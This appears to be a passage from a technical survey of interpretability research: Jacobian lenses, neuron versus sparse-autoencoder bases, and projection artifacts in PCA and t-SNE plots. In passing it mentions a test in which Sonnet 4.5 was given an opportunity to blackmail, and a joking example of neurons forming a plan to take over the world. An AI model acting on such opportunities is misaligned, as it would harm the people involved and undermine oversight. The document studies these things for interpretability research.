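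Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as an alternative. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a small change in the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final activation at the same or a later position $t'$. They average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 text sequences. If $z_{t'}$ is the final activation at position $t'$, then

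$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right).$$

To read an activation at layer $\ell$, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix.

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes a direction's general effect with its effect in that particular prompt. Averaging over as few as ten sequences was enough to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts.

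| Lens | Map applied before the unembedding | Source of the map | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | No fitting | Noise in early layers |
| Tuned | Matrix and offset | Training to match the final prediction | Skips intermediate steps |
| Jacobian | Average Jacobian | Average effects on present and later positions | Only single tokens; noise in early layers |

On the web-spinning prompt, the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, several layers before the logit lens did.

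The Jacobian also changes the angles between concepts. Suppose the later layers add the second coordinate of an activation to its first, and the unembedding vectors are $(1,0)$ for "cat" and $(0,1)$ for "dog". Then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The J-lens vector for token $y$ is $v_y = J^\top u_y$, which is $(1,1)$ for "cat" and $(0,1)$ for "dog". The vectors for the two words are at right angles under the logit lens and 45 degrees apart under the J-lens. If we ignore normalisation, we can extend the distance formula to earlier layers by replacing $\Sigma$ with $J^\top \Sigma J$.

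*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* points out that a small step along $v_y$ raises the average logit of $y$ faster than an equally long step in any other direction. This assumes Euclidean length. Under an invertible change of coordinates, J-lens vectors change as probes do, not as directions added to activations do, so Yao and colleagues' warning about confusing the two applies here too. Gurnee and colleagues use the same vectors to read and to steer, and the justification for doing both has to come from their experiments.

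### What the average keeps and what it loses

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the average Jacobian as a regression. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, it equals the matrix that best predicts the average of the current and later final activations from the current activation. They derive a formula for the error when activations are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, this error grew with distance from the output, which could explain why the lens works poorly in early layers.

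Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real activations are far from Gaussian, partly because of outliers. They show instead that the length of $Jv$, for a unit direction $v$, is the product of three quantities:

- the average size of the effect that a step along $v$ has on final activations
- how consistent that effect is across later positions
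- how consistent it is across contexts

For example, suppose a step along $v$ raises the score of "cat" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The step changes the score in every context, but its average effect is zero, so the J-lens misses it. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed the predicted preferences in a toy transformer trained to track hidden states, where they could control how consistent each effect was.

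None of the three quantities depends on how much activations vary along $v$, so a direction that the J-lens emphasises can account for almost all of the variance in the activations or almost none.

### The J-space is not a subspace

A model has more tokens than residual-stream dimensions, so its J-lens vectors form an overcomplete dictionary. Together they usually span the whole residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors (typically at most 25) with non-negative coefficients.

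The J-space is a collection of cones. For example, if the J-lens vectors in a plane are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and only one can be active at a time, the J-space consists of the two positive half-axes. It isn't a linear subspace, because it contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but not their sum $(1,1)$. Splitting an activation into a J-space part and a remainder therefore means searching for the nearest sparse combination of J-lens vectors. This resembles using an SAE, except that the dictionary comes from the model's vocabulary and downstream layers.

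In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once, meaning that each improved the reconstruction more than a random direction did. The share of variance they explained, after subtracting what random directions explained, never exceeded 10%. *J-Space* warns against reading this as 10% of the model's dimensions or information. Variance measures neither, and the J-lens vectors in these layers point in directions throughout most of the residual stream.

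Gurnee and colleagues also compared the pattern of similarities among J-lens vectors at different layers. The layers fell into three blocks. Up to about a third of the way through the model, the vectors occupied few dimensions and the readouts were mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, the pattern was fairly stable and the readouts were often words for abstract concepts. In the last few layers, the readouts were mainly the next token.

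The early noise might come from the lens rather than the model, so it helps to have a test that doesn't use the lens. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences that mention a country and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. At each layer, they measured where the activation fell on the line between the activations for the two unmixed countries. As the mixture changed, the activation moved smoothly along this line in early layers, but from about layer 38 it stayed near one end and then jumped to the other. The model seems to start representing a single country, rather than a mixture, at about the depth where the J-lens starts to work, but the lens may still miss content in earlier layers.

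### Testing whether the model uses the J-space

To test a concept's role, Gurnee and colleagues swapped an activation's coordinates along two J-lens vectors and left the component orthogonal to both vectors unchanged. When the model was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" and "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

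They also checked whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. For each concept, they took the average activation after a request to talk about it and subtracted the average for other concepts. Only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance lay in the J-space. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, while they swapped part of the chosen item's vector for the same part of another item's. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders, rescaled to the same size.

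That result partly follows from the definition of J-lens vectors as the directions that most affect which words the model produces. The test on intermediate steps is more informative, since the model never has to output the intermediate word. The researchers built probes for the intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split each probe into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the success rate for the remainder fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to have passed through the J-space in later layers.

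One swap can also affect several kinds of question. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In a wider test of 16 such questions, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept's J-lens vector was weakly active, as it was for number words.

The model also stores concepts it uses outside the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while the researchers exchanged the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". The model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. More generally, removing the most active J-space directions had little effect on multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification but severely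 damaged multi-step reasoning.

The logit lens has some of the same strengths. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens found the concepts more reliably than the logit lens, though the difference was small on two of the sets. Removing J-lens directions on the multi-step prompts changed the output about twice as much as removing logit-lens directions. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so the best directions for predicting an output may not be the ones the model uses to compute it.

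### One feature, many effects on the output

An SAE feature has a single decoder direction, so removing the feature always moves the reconstructed activation along the same line. The later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the logits, depending on the context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied the shape of these changes.

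For each context $c$ in which feature $j$ fires, they calculated

$$\Delta_j(c) = \text{logits}\big(\hat x_c - f_j d_j\big) - \text{logits}\big(\hat x_c\big),$$

where $\hat x_c$ is the SAE's reconstruction, $f_j$ is the feature's strength and $d_j$ is its decoder direction. Comparing two reconstructions, instead of a reconstruction with the original activation, keeps the SAE's general reconstruction error out of the result. The changes from all contexts form a cloud in logit space. The method first tests whether the cloud follows one direction. If it doesn't, the method distinguishes between patterns such as sign flips along one axis, several separate directions, a low-dimensional spread and a diffuse cloud.

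Without any later layers or normalisation, every change would be a multiple of $W d_j$, so every cloud would be a line. Hoang and colleagues found that few clouds were lines when they used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the activations after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. A feature may therefore have no single direction in logit space, even if it is easy to describe and affects the output.

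They distinguished two kinds of feature by task. Value-like features help the model recall facts, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features help it follow a pattern in the prompt, for example by finding an earlier occurrence of a word sequence and copying the word that came next. The effects of value-like features more often had low-dimensional structure, though usually spanning several directions, while those of pointer-like features were mostly diffuse.

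We should expect the tasks alone to produce some of this contrast. If a copying feature raises the score of "apple" in one prompt and "ring" in another, the two changes are at right angles even though the feature copies a word both times. Measuring the change in the score of whichever word the model should copy might reveal one consistent effect. The spread in logit space matters to anyone who wants to steer with the feature, but it doesn't show that the feature's function varies.

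Hoang and colleagues also selected the two groups in different ways. They found value-like features by searching for sets that could change one fact about a city in an intervention, which yielded 2,828 to 12,900 features per SAE. They selected pointer-like features by where those features fired on prompts the model answered correctly, which yielded 4 to 78 per copying or rule-following task. Using one selection method for both groups would help separate the effect of a feature's role from the effect of the selection method.

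This classification describes each feature on its own, so it differs from grouping features that fire together. Features for two different countries might have similar effects on the output but never fire on the same token, while other features might always fire together but change the scores of different words. Comparing groups based on joint firing with groups based on logit changes would show how often such mismatches occur.

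### Geometry around the predicted token

A researcher can measure activations relative to the one token the model is about to produce, rather than the whole vocabulary. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) calls that token's unembedding vector the prediction direction and uses it to divide activations from 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

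The method splits each activation into four orthogonal parts. P is the component along the prediction direction. D contains the directions along which the prompts differ most once P is removed, and S contains the directions of greatest variance once D is also removed. F is the remainder, which spans thousands of dimensions. The participation ratio determines the number of directions in D and S, with D limited to between 2 and 12.

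Guda found that the prediction direction was nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variance. For example, if the variances along two axes are 100 and 1 and the prediction direction is $(0,1)$, the first principal component contributes nothing to the predicted token's score. A plot of the first few principal components could therefore miss the differences that determine the next word.

P, D and S together occupied fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts with one-word answers, and this number didn't grow with model width. Guda concludes that models make predictions through a narrow interface and use extra width for other computation. Disturbing D changed the output immediately and often changed the task the model seemed to be doing, while disturbing S affected the output only several tokens later. F had little direct influence on the next token's score, but the model still needed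 it at every step.

These interventions are the strongest part of the study. The claim about a narrow interface is weaker, because the method chooses D and S by variance, not by their effect on the logits. If the prediction direction is nearly orthogonal to the main directions of variance, removing it hardly changes them, and D should be close to ordinary principal components. The upper limit on D also stops it from growing freely in wider models. Guda reports that more varied prompts increase the number of dimensions, so the estimate depends on the prompts as well as the model. Ranking directions by the centred logit distance they produce would measure the readout's size more directly.

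As with logit distances, it would also be better to subtract the mean unembedding vector $\bar u$ from the prediction direction first.

### Concepts without a word and information for later

Output directions are easy to interpret because each corresponds to a token, but many concepts don't have a token of their own. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the J-lens showed only "black". For an unstated step involving photosynthesis, it showed "phot".

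Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens for about 12,700 common words. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each word, averaged the activations just before the word, subtracted the average for all words, and multiplied the result by the inverse covariance of the activations. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas the J-lens did much worse on longer words. But the template lens sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone still has to list the words in advance.

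A list of words also leaves out relations. If the list contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell from it whether the model has connected the number to the legs. Word lists also represent graded concepts poorly, since the positions between "warm" and "hot" on a temperature curve have no names.

Information that the model could put into words may not appear in the J-lens if the current task doesn't require the model to state it. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage and broke the lines at about the right width, although no number words appeared in the J-lens. Swapping the vectors for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties didn't change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line's length, number words appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A word's absence is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

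The logits at one position can also miss information that the model uses later. They score only the next token, but attention lets later positions use that position's intermediate activations for other purposes. Gurnee and colleagues added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout a user's message that asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The model didn't write "lightning" immediately, but it named the word when it came to say what the thought was.

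The J-lens can detect some of this because it averages over later positions. At the start of the second line of a couplet, it showed "fight", the rhyme planned for the end of that line. But its reach is limited. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's size, and that many of the strongest effects are at the same or a nearby position. An effect that reverses from one later position to the next can also cancel in the average. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that would detect such effects by giving later positions alternating weights, and they demonstrate it on their toy task.

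## Are individual neurons a better basis than learned features?

MLP neurons, like the token directions behind the J-lens, come with the model, so using them doesn't require training a dictionary. Several studies from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon.

### Where the axes come from

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the network's operations single out. MLP neurons have one because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons receive $(1,-1)$, ReLU returns $(1,0)$. If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, it becomes $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. The rotation therefore changes the layer's result. Swapping two neurons, or doubling one neuron's input and halving its output weights, would leave the result the same.

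The residual stream has no such step. Rotating it, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so in principle its coordinates are no more meaningful than random directions.

Trained models depart from this principle. Rogue dimensions and massive activations lie along individual coordinates, which would be unlikely if all directions were equivalent. In 2023, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah at Anthropic ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as the cause, and tentatively attributed this alignment to Adam, a widely used optimizer.

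Training with Adam can favour the coordinate axes even though the architecture doesn't, because Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's gradient. On the first step, a gradient of $(10,1)$ therefore gives an update along $(1,1)$. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is $(6.36, 7.78)$. Adam's update is then along $(1,1)$ in the rotated coordinates, which is the direction $(1,0)$ in the original ones. Plain gradient descent would move in the same direction in both coordinate systems. An axis favoured in this way may have unusually large values without representing any concept.

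### The case against neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to apparently unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Neurons looked like a worse basis in language models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a blinded rater score neurons and SAE features from a one-layer model, and the features scored much higher. The median neuron got 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started instead with properties of the text. They trained classifiers to detect each property using only $k$ neurons, and varied $k$ to study how many neurons a model uses to represent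 it.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons, which many people took as evidence of it. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, but this can also happen without superposition. For example, if a layer with two neurons stores two concepts along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the directions are at right angles. A rotation would make each neuron respond to only one concept, without an overcomplete dictionary.

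*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares neurons with the principal components of the activations in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and participants in a user study found the components easier to interpret. Principal components capture at least as much variance as any other set of the same number of directions, which probably makes their explanations more complete. The user study's result depends less on this advantage, but it covers only one old network.

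### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons and SAE features by the size of the circuits they produce. A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. The main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The score $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one. For each of four sentence templates, Arora and colleagues selected units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 more.

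To test a circuit $C$, they set every other unit of the same kind to its average activation. With $M$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with all such units averaged,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the score is 5 in the full model, 1 with every unit fixed at its average, and 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is $(4.6 - 1)/(5 - 1) = 0.9$. They also ran the opposite test, fixing the circuit's units at their averages and leaving the rest intact. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

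Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output as the baseline for SAEs. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations, which the MLP's second matrix multiplies to produce that output, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suspect the circuits shrank because the neuron activations have a privileged basis. The second matrix can spread a single neuron's activation across all 4,096 coordinates of the output.

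SAE features still had a small lead, but it disappeared with a better method for choosing neurons. The first method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other and averages the effect on the score. The better method, RelP, treats the nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers for the given input and needs only one backward pass through the model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position.

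Neurons also have practical advantages over SAE features, since they leave no reconstruction error and don't change with an SAE's random seed. But the 200 neurons don't fully explain agreement, because the attention layers kept running throughout. The task is also simple, requiring the model only to track whether one noun is singular or plural.

In the paper's second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer. This is better evidence that neurons can represent concepts than the small circuit for verbs, whose neurons could still fire for unrelated reasons on other inputs.

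### "Already clean"

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that most neurons do have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented InceptionV1's apparent superposition, and started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure.

Each neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two values read from the residual stream. One acts as a gate, and the other can be positive or negative, so the neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these positive and negative sides, or poles, have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

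Counting poles makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and those two functions could still be unrelated.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts detecting things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other mixtures turned out to have a hidden common element. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on Bengali text. The addresses, once decoded, contained "pr" words.

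The researcher now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. These extra cases matter because almost any two images have something in common, so a description that fits only cats and cars would be weak evidence.

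The essay also disputes the idea that neurons are messy because networks have too few of them. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for particular kinds. The superposition hypothesis would suggest that these neurons mix unrelated things, but they did not. In a version with the original size and training data but a better architecture, he found 99–100% of neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. These results are for image classifiers, and they don't show that language models never use superposition.

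Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him and he considers the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The objection seems right for recursive generalization. The history of the "iy" neuron explains why its meanings ended up together, but someone who sees it fire still can't tell whether the text contains "diy" or "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. He argues that why meanings share a neuron matters more than the exact count. That priority is reasonable for explaining how networks learn, but less so for using a neuron as a detector.

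The 1.7% and 90% figures also aren't directly comparable, as Mowshowitz points out, because the models and criteria differ. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with newer tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is again what counts as one main meaning.

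### The technical paper and the replies

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

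They also traced what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output, then grouped these pathways into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given only a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related subject. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what a neuron responds to most strongly, but not much evidence about the neuron's other uses.

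inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity test to 23 open models. For each one, the study found the smallest number of neurons that kept the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold, and it rose in the other families of ordinary (dense) models too.

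| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are compatible with a 200-neuron circuit for agreement, because that circuit explains one contrast between two verb forms, whereas the table covers everything the model predicts. But they do limit how useful readable neurons can be, since nobody can follow 286,000 of them for every token, however clear each description is. The study doesn't test the 90% estimate, though inneratom-ai plans to test it.

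Another reply is that a description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in unfamiliar situations, including those where a model might behave harmfully in ways no one has yet observed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that anticipating such behaviour was one of the field's original aims.

### A readable axis is not yet a concept

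*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the J-lens to read what neurons add to the residual stream. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so its output can be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" in two prompts with little in common, one about who wrote a Gospel and the other about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords.

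In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure covers only concepts that the J-lens can detect, and it doesn't mean that the inputs had a single meaning. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to the fact, so the concept is a pattern across many neurons that can be interpreted individually.

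The same point applies to the cat-and-car neuron. Suppose cats activate neurons for V shapes and fur, and cars activate neurons for V shapes and wheels. The neurons then show that cats and cars have V shapes in common, which an SAE with one feature for cats and another for cars would hide, although none of these neurons represents cats on its own.

Understanding each neuron also does not guarantee that we understand them in combination. In Nanda's example in the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

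Poles also cause a problem for cosine similarity. If the two poles of one neuron respond to unrelated subjects, the subjects look like opposites along that neuron's axis. They would look unrelated if each pole had its own coordinate, as in the earlier two-feature code. However, their direct effects on the residual stream are opposite, because the neuron adds its vector for one subject and subtracts it for the other.

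Choosing neurons also doesn't guarantee orthogonal directions in the residual stream. Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons but writes to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors that the neurons add can't all be orthogonal. The neurons form a basis for the layer's own activations but an overcomplete dictionary for the stream. Two neurons that are orthogonal in the layer's activation space can add vectors to the stream that have a cosine similarity of 0.9.

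Whether neurons are good enough depends on the use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled training examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than trained classifiers. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

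## When does a projection or a selection step create the structure it shows?

Researchers have too many neurons, SAE features and raw activations to look at them all, so they project the data onto a few dimensions to plot it, or select a short list of units to study. Either step can produce a striking pattern from data that have no such structure.

### Arches and waves

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. PCA only rotates the data until the researcher drops the later components, so it cannot bend a straight line. But its plots are easy to misread when items become gradually less similar along some ordering.

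Suppose a path consists of many steps of equal length, each in a new random direction of a high-dimensional space. The steps are nearly at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras the path is only about 10 step lengths from its start after 100 steps. A straight path would be 100 step lengths away, so this one must curve. If $t$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, a long path's coordinates along its principal components follow $\cos(\pi t)$, $\cos(2\pi t)$, $\cos(3\pi t)$ and so on. The $j$-th component accounts for $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$ of the variance, which is 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three.

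Because $\cos(2\pi t) = 2\cos^2(\pi t) - 1$, a plot of the second component against the first is a parabola. The second component adds no information to the first. It is high at both ends and low in the middle. If the items were words from "freezing" to "boiling", a researcher might mistake it for a separate concept of extremeness. The later components look like waves, although nothing in the path repeats.

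Statisticians have long known the arch as a "horseshoe". *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) applies multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into a map, to 2005 votes in the US House of Representatives and analyses the horseshoe that results. The paper proves that data with an underlying order produce horseshoes when only the short distances are informative.

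In a 2023 paper, the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn gave the waves a newer name, "phantom oscillations". Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on that paper, warn that dimensionality reduction optimises particular statistical properties, and the result may not match the most intuitive explanation. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. Its simulation used 100 mutually independent variables, half of them random walks and half white noise, measured at 100 points in time. The first three components still seemed to explain 38% of the variance, compared with about 3% if the variance were spread evenly.

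Transformers are prone to this because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the outputs of successive layers pointed in unrelated directions, a token's path through the layers would be a random walk, and a PCA plot of that path would show an arch. So an arch like this is not evidence that the model has early, middle and late phases.

Some waves in a projection reflect real structure. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), an interpretability study of networks trained on nuclear physics, phantom oscillations, which the projection itself creates, typically have a different frequency in each component, with the lowest frequencies explaining the most variance. The study's plots of proton numbers separate even from odd, which smoothness would not produce because it puts neighbouring numbers close together.

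### The circle of months

Waves in the principal components can also reflect a real regularity in the training data. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain in this way why language models arrange the months in a circle. They start from how often two words appear near each other, compared with what chance would give:

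$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their individual probabilities. Earlier work had shown that word-embedding models such as word2vec essentially learn the main eigenvectors of the matrix $M$. Karkada and colleagues found that when $i$ and $j$ are months, $M_{ij}$ depends almost entirely on the time between them, so it is roughly the same for April and June as for October and December. They call this translation symmetry and prove that, for a repeating cycle, it makes every principal component a sine or cosine wave.

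Suppose each of the four seasons has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.4 with the seasons next to it and 0.1 with the opposite one. After centring, the similarity matrix has eigenvalues 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The first two components place winter, spring, summer and autumn at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, in order around a circle, and account for 86% of the variance. The third separates winter and summer from spring and autumn.

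The same theory covers sequences that don't repeat. For historical years, it predicts an open curve with smaller ripples in the later components, much like the random walk's arch. Both predictions closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of large language models.

The months (excluding "May") still formed a circle in the right order even after Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the 25,000-word Wikipedia matrix and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the rest. Words such as "ski" and "beach" explain this, because each occurs more often with some months than with others. Adding a handful of highly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, while adding number words was not.

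These results are good evidence that the vectors do lie in a circle and that PCA didn't create it. But finding the circle in a language model doesn't show that the model uses it for calendar arithmetic, because word2vec also has the circle of months and never answers questions such as "What is five months after November?" A successful linear probe is also weak evidence of use, since Karkada and colleagues prove that a probe can recover a year or a location from a modest number of these waves.

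Karkada and colleagues make a similar distinction between explaining where a geometry comes from and explaining how a model uses it. They think that models use such structure, and cite several studies that report this. To test this for the months of the year, one would move an activation along the circle from March to June and check whether the answer to "two months later" changes from May to August. An equally large move off the circle should not have this effect. The temperature curve that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama passed a similar test.

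Even a successful intervention may not show how the model computes its answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, so finding the twelve months arranged in a circle does not necessarily mean that the model adds modulo 12.

### What t-SNE and UMAP discard

PCA plots distort distances only by leaving out components. t-SNE and UMAP, the two most popular nonlinear methods, discard some distances before they draw anything. t-SNE first converts the distance $d_{ij}$ between points $i$ and $j$ into a similarity,

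$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)},$$

and then arranges the points in a plane to match these similarities as well as it can. It chooses a separate width $\sigma_i$ for each point so that all points have the same effective number of neighbours, a setting known as the perplexity.

t-SNE discards how spread out a cluster is when it chooses a kernel width for each point. If a cluster is far from all other points and has more members than the perplexity, making it ten times as wide doesn't change the similarities. Every distance inside the cluster grows tenfold, but t-SNE also chooses kernel widths ten times as large, so it can't draw the wide cluster any differently from the narrow one.

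Most information about the gaps between clusters disappears as well. With a width of 1, a point 10 units away contributes $e^{-50}$ to the sum and a point 20 units away contributes $e^{-200}$. Both are practically zero, so the plot can't reliably show which of two distant clusters is farther away. UMAP has the same two problems, because it uses only a fixed number of nearest neighbours for each point and rescales their distances to the local spacing.

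Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tested t-SNE on artificial data in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*. Two clusters came out about the same size in the plot, although one was ten times as spread out as the other in the data. When they plotted 500 points from a single 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud with a perplexity of 2, the plot seemed to show distinct clusters. In *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) tested t-SNE and UMAP on biological data and found extensive distortion. They also forced the data into the outline of an elephant, and on their measures this preserved the relations between cell types about as well as the two methods did.

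Some distortion is unavoidable in two dimensions, because at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart. If twelve concepts have feature codes of equal length at right angles to one another, every pair of codes is equally far apart. Any flat picture still has to put some pairs closer together than others, so closeness in the picture is not evidence that those concepts are related.

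### Why agreement between plots is weak evidence

Researchers sometimes make the same plot with several methods and treat agreement as confirmation. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) follow 150 short prompts through the layers of three small language models in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*. As one of four controls, they repeat the plots with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. They expect the geometry to be consistent across methods and say this would rule out structure caused by the projection.

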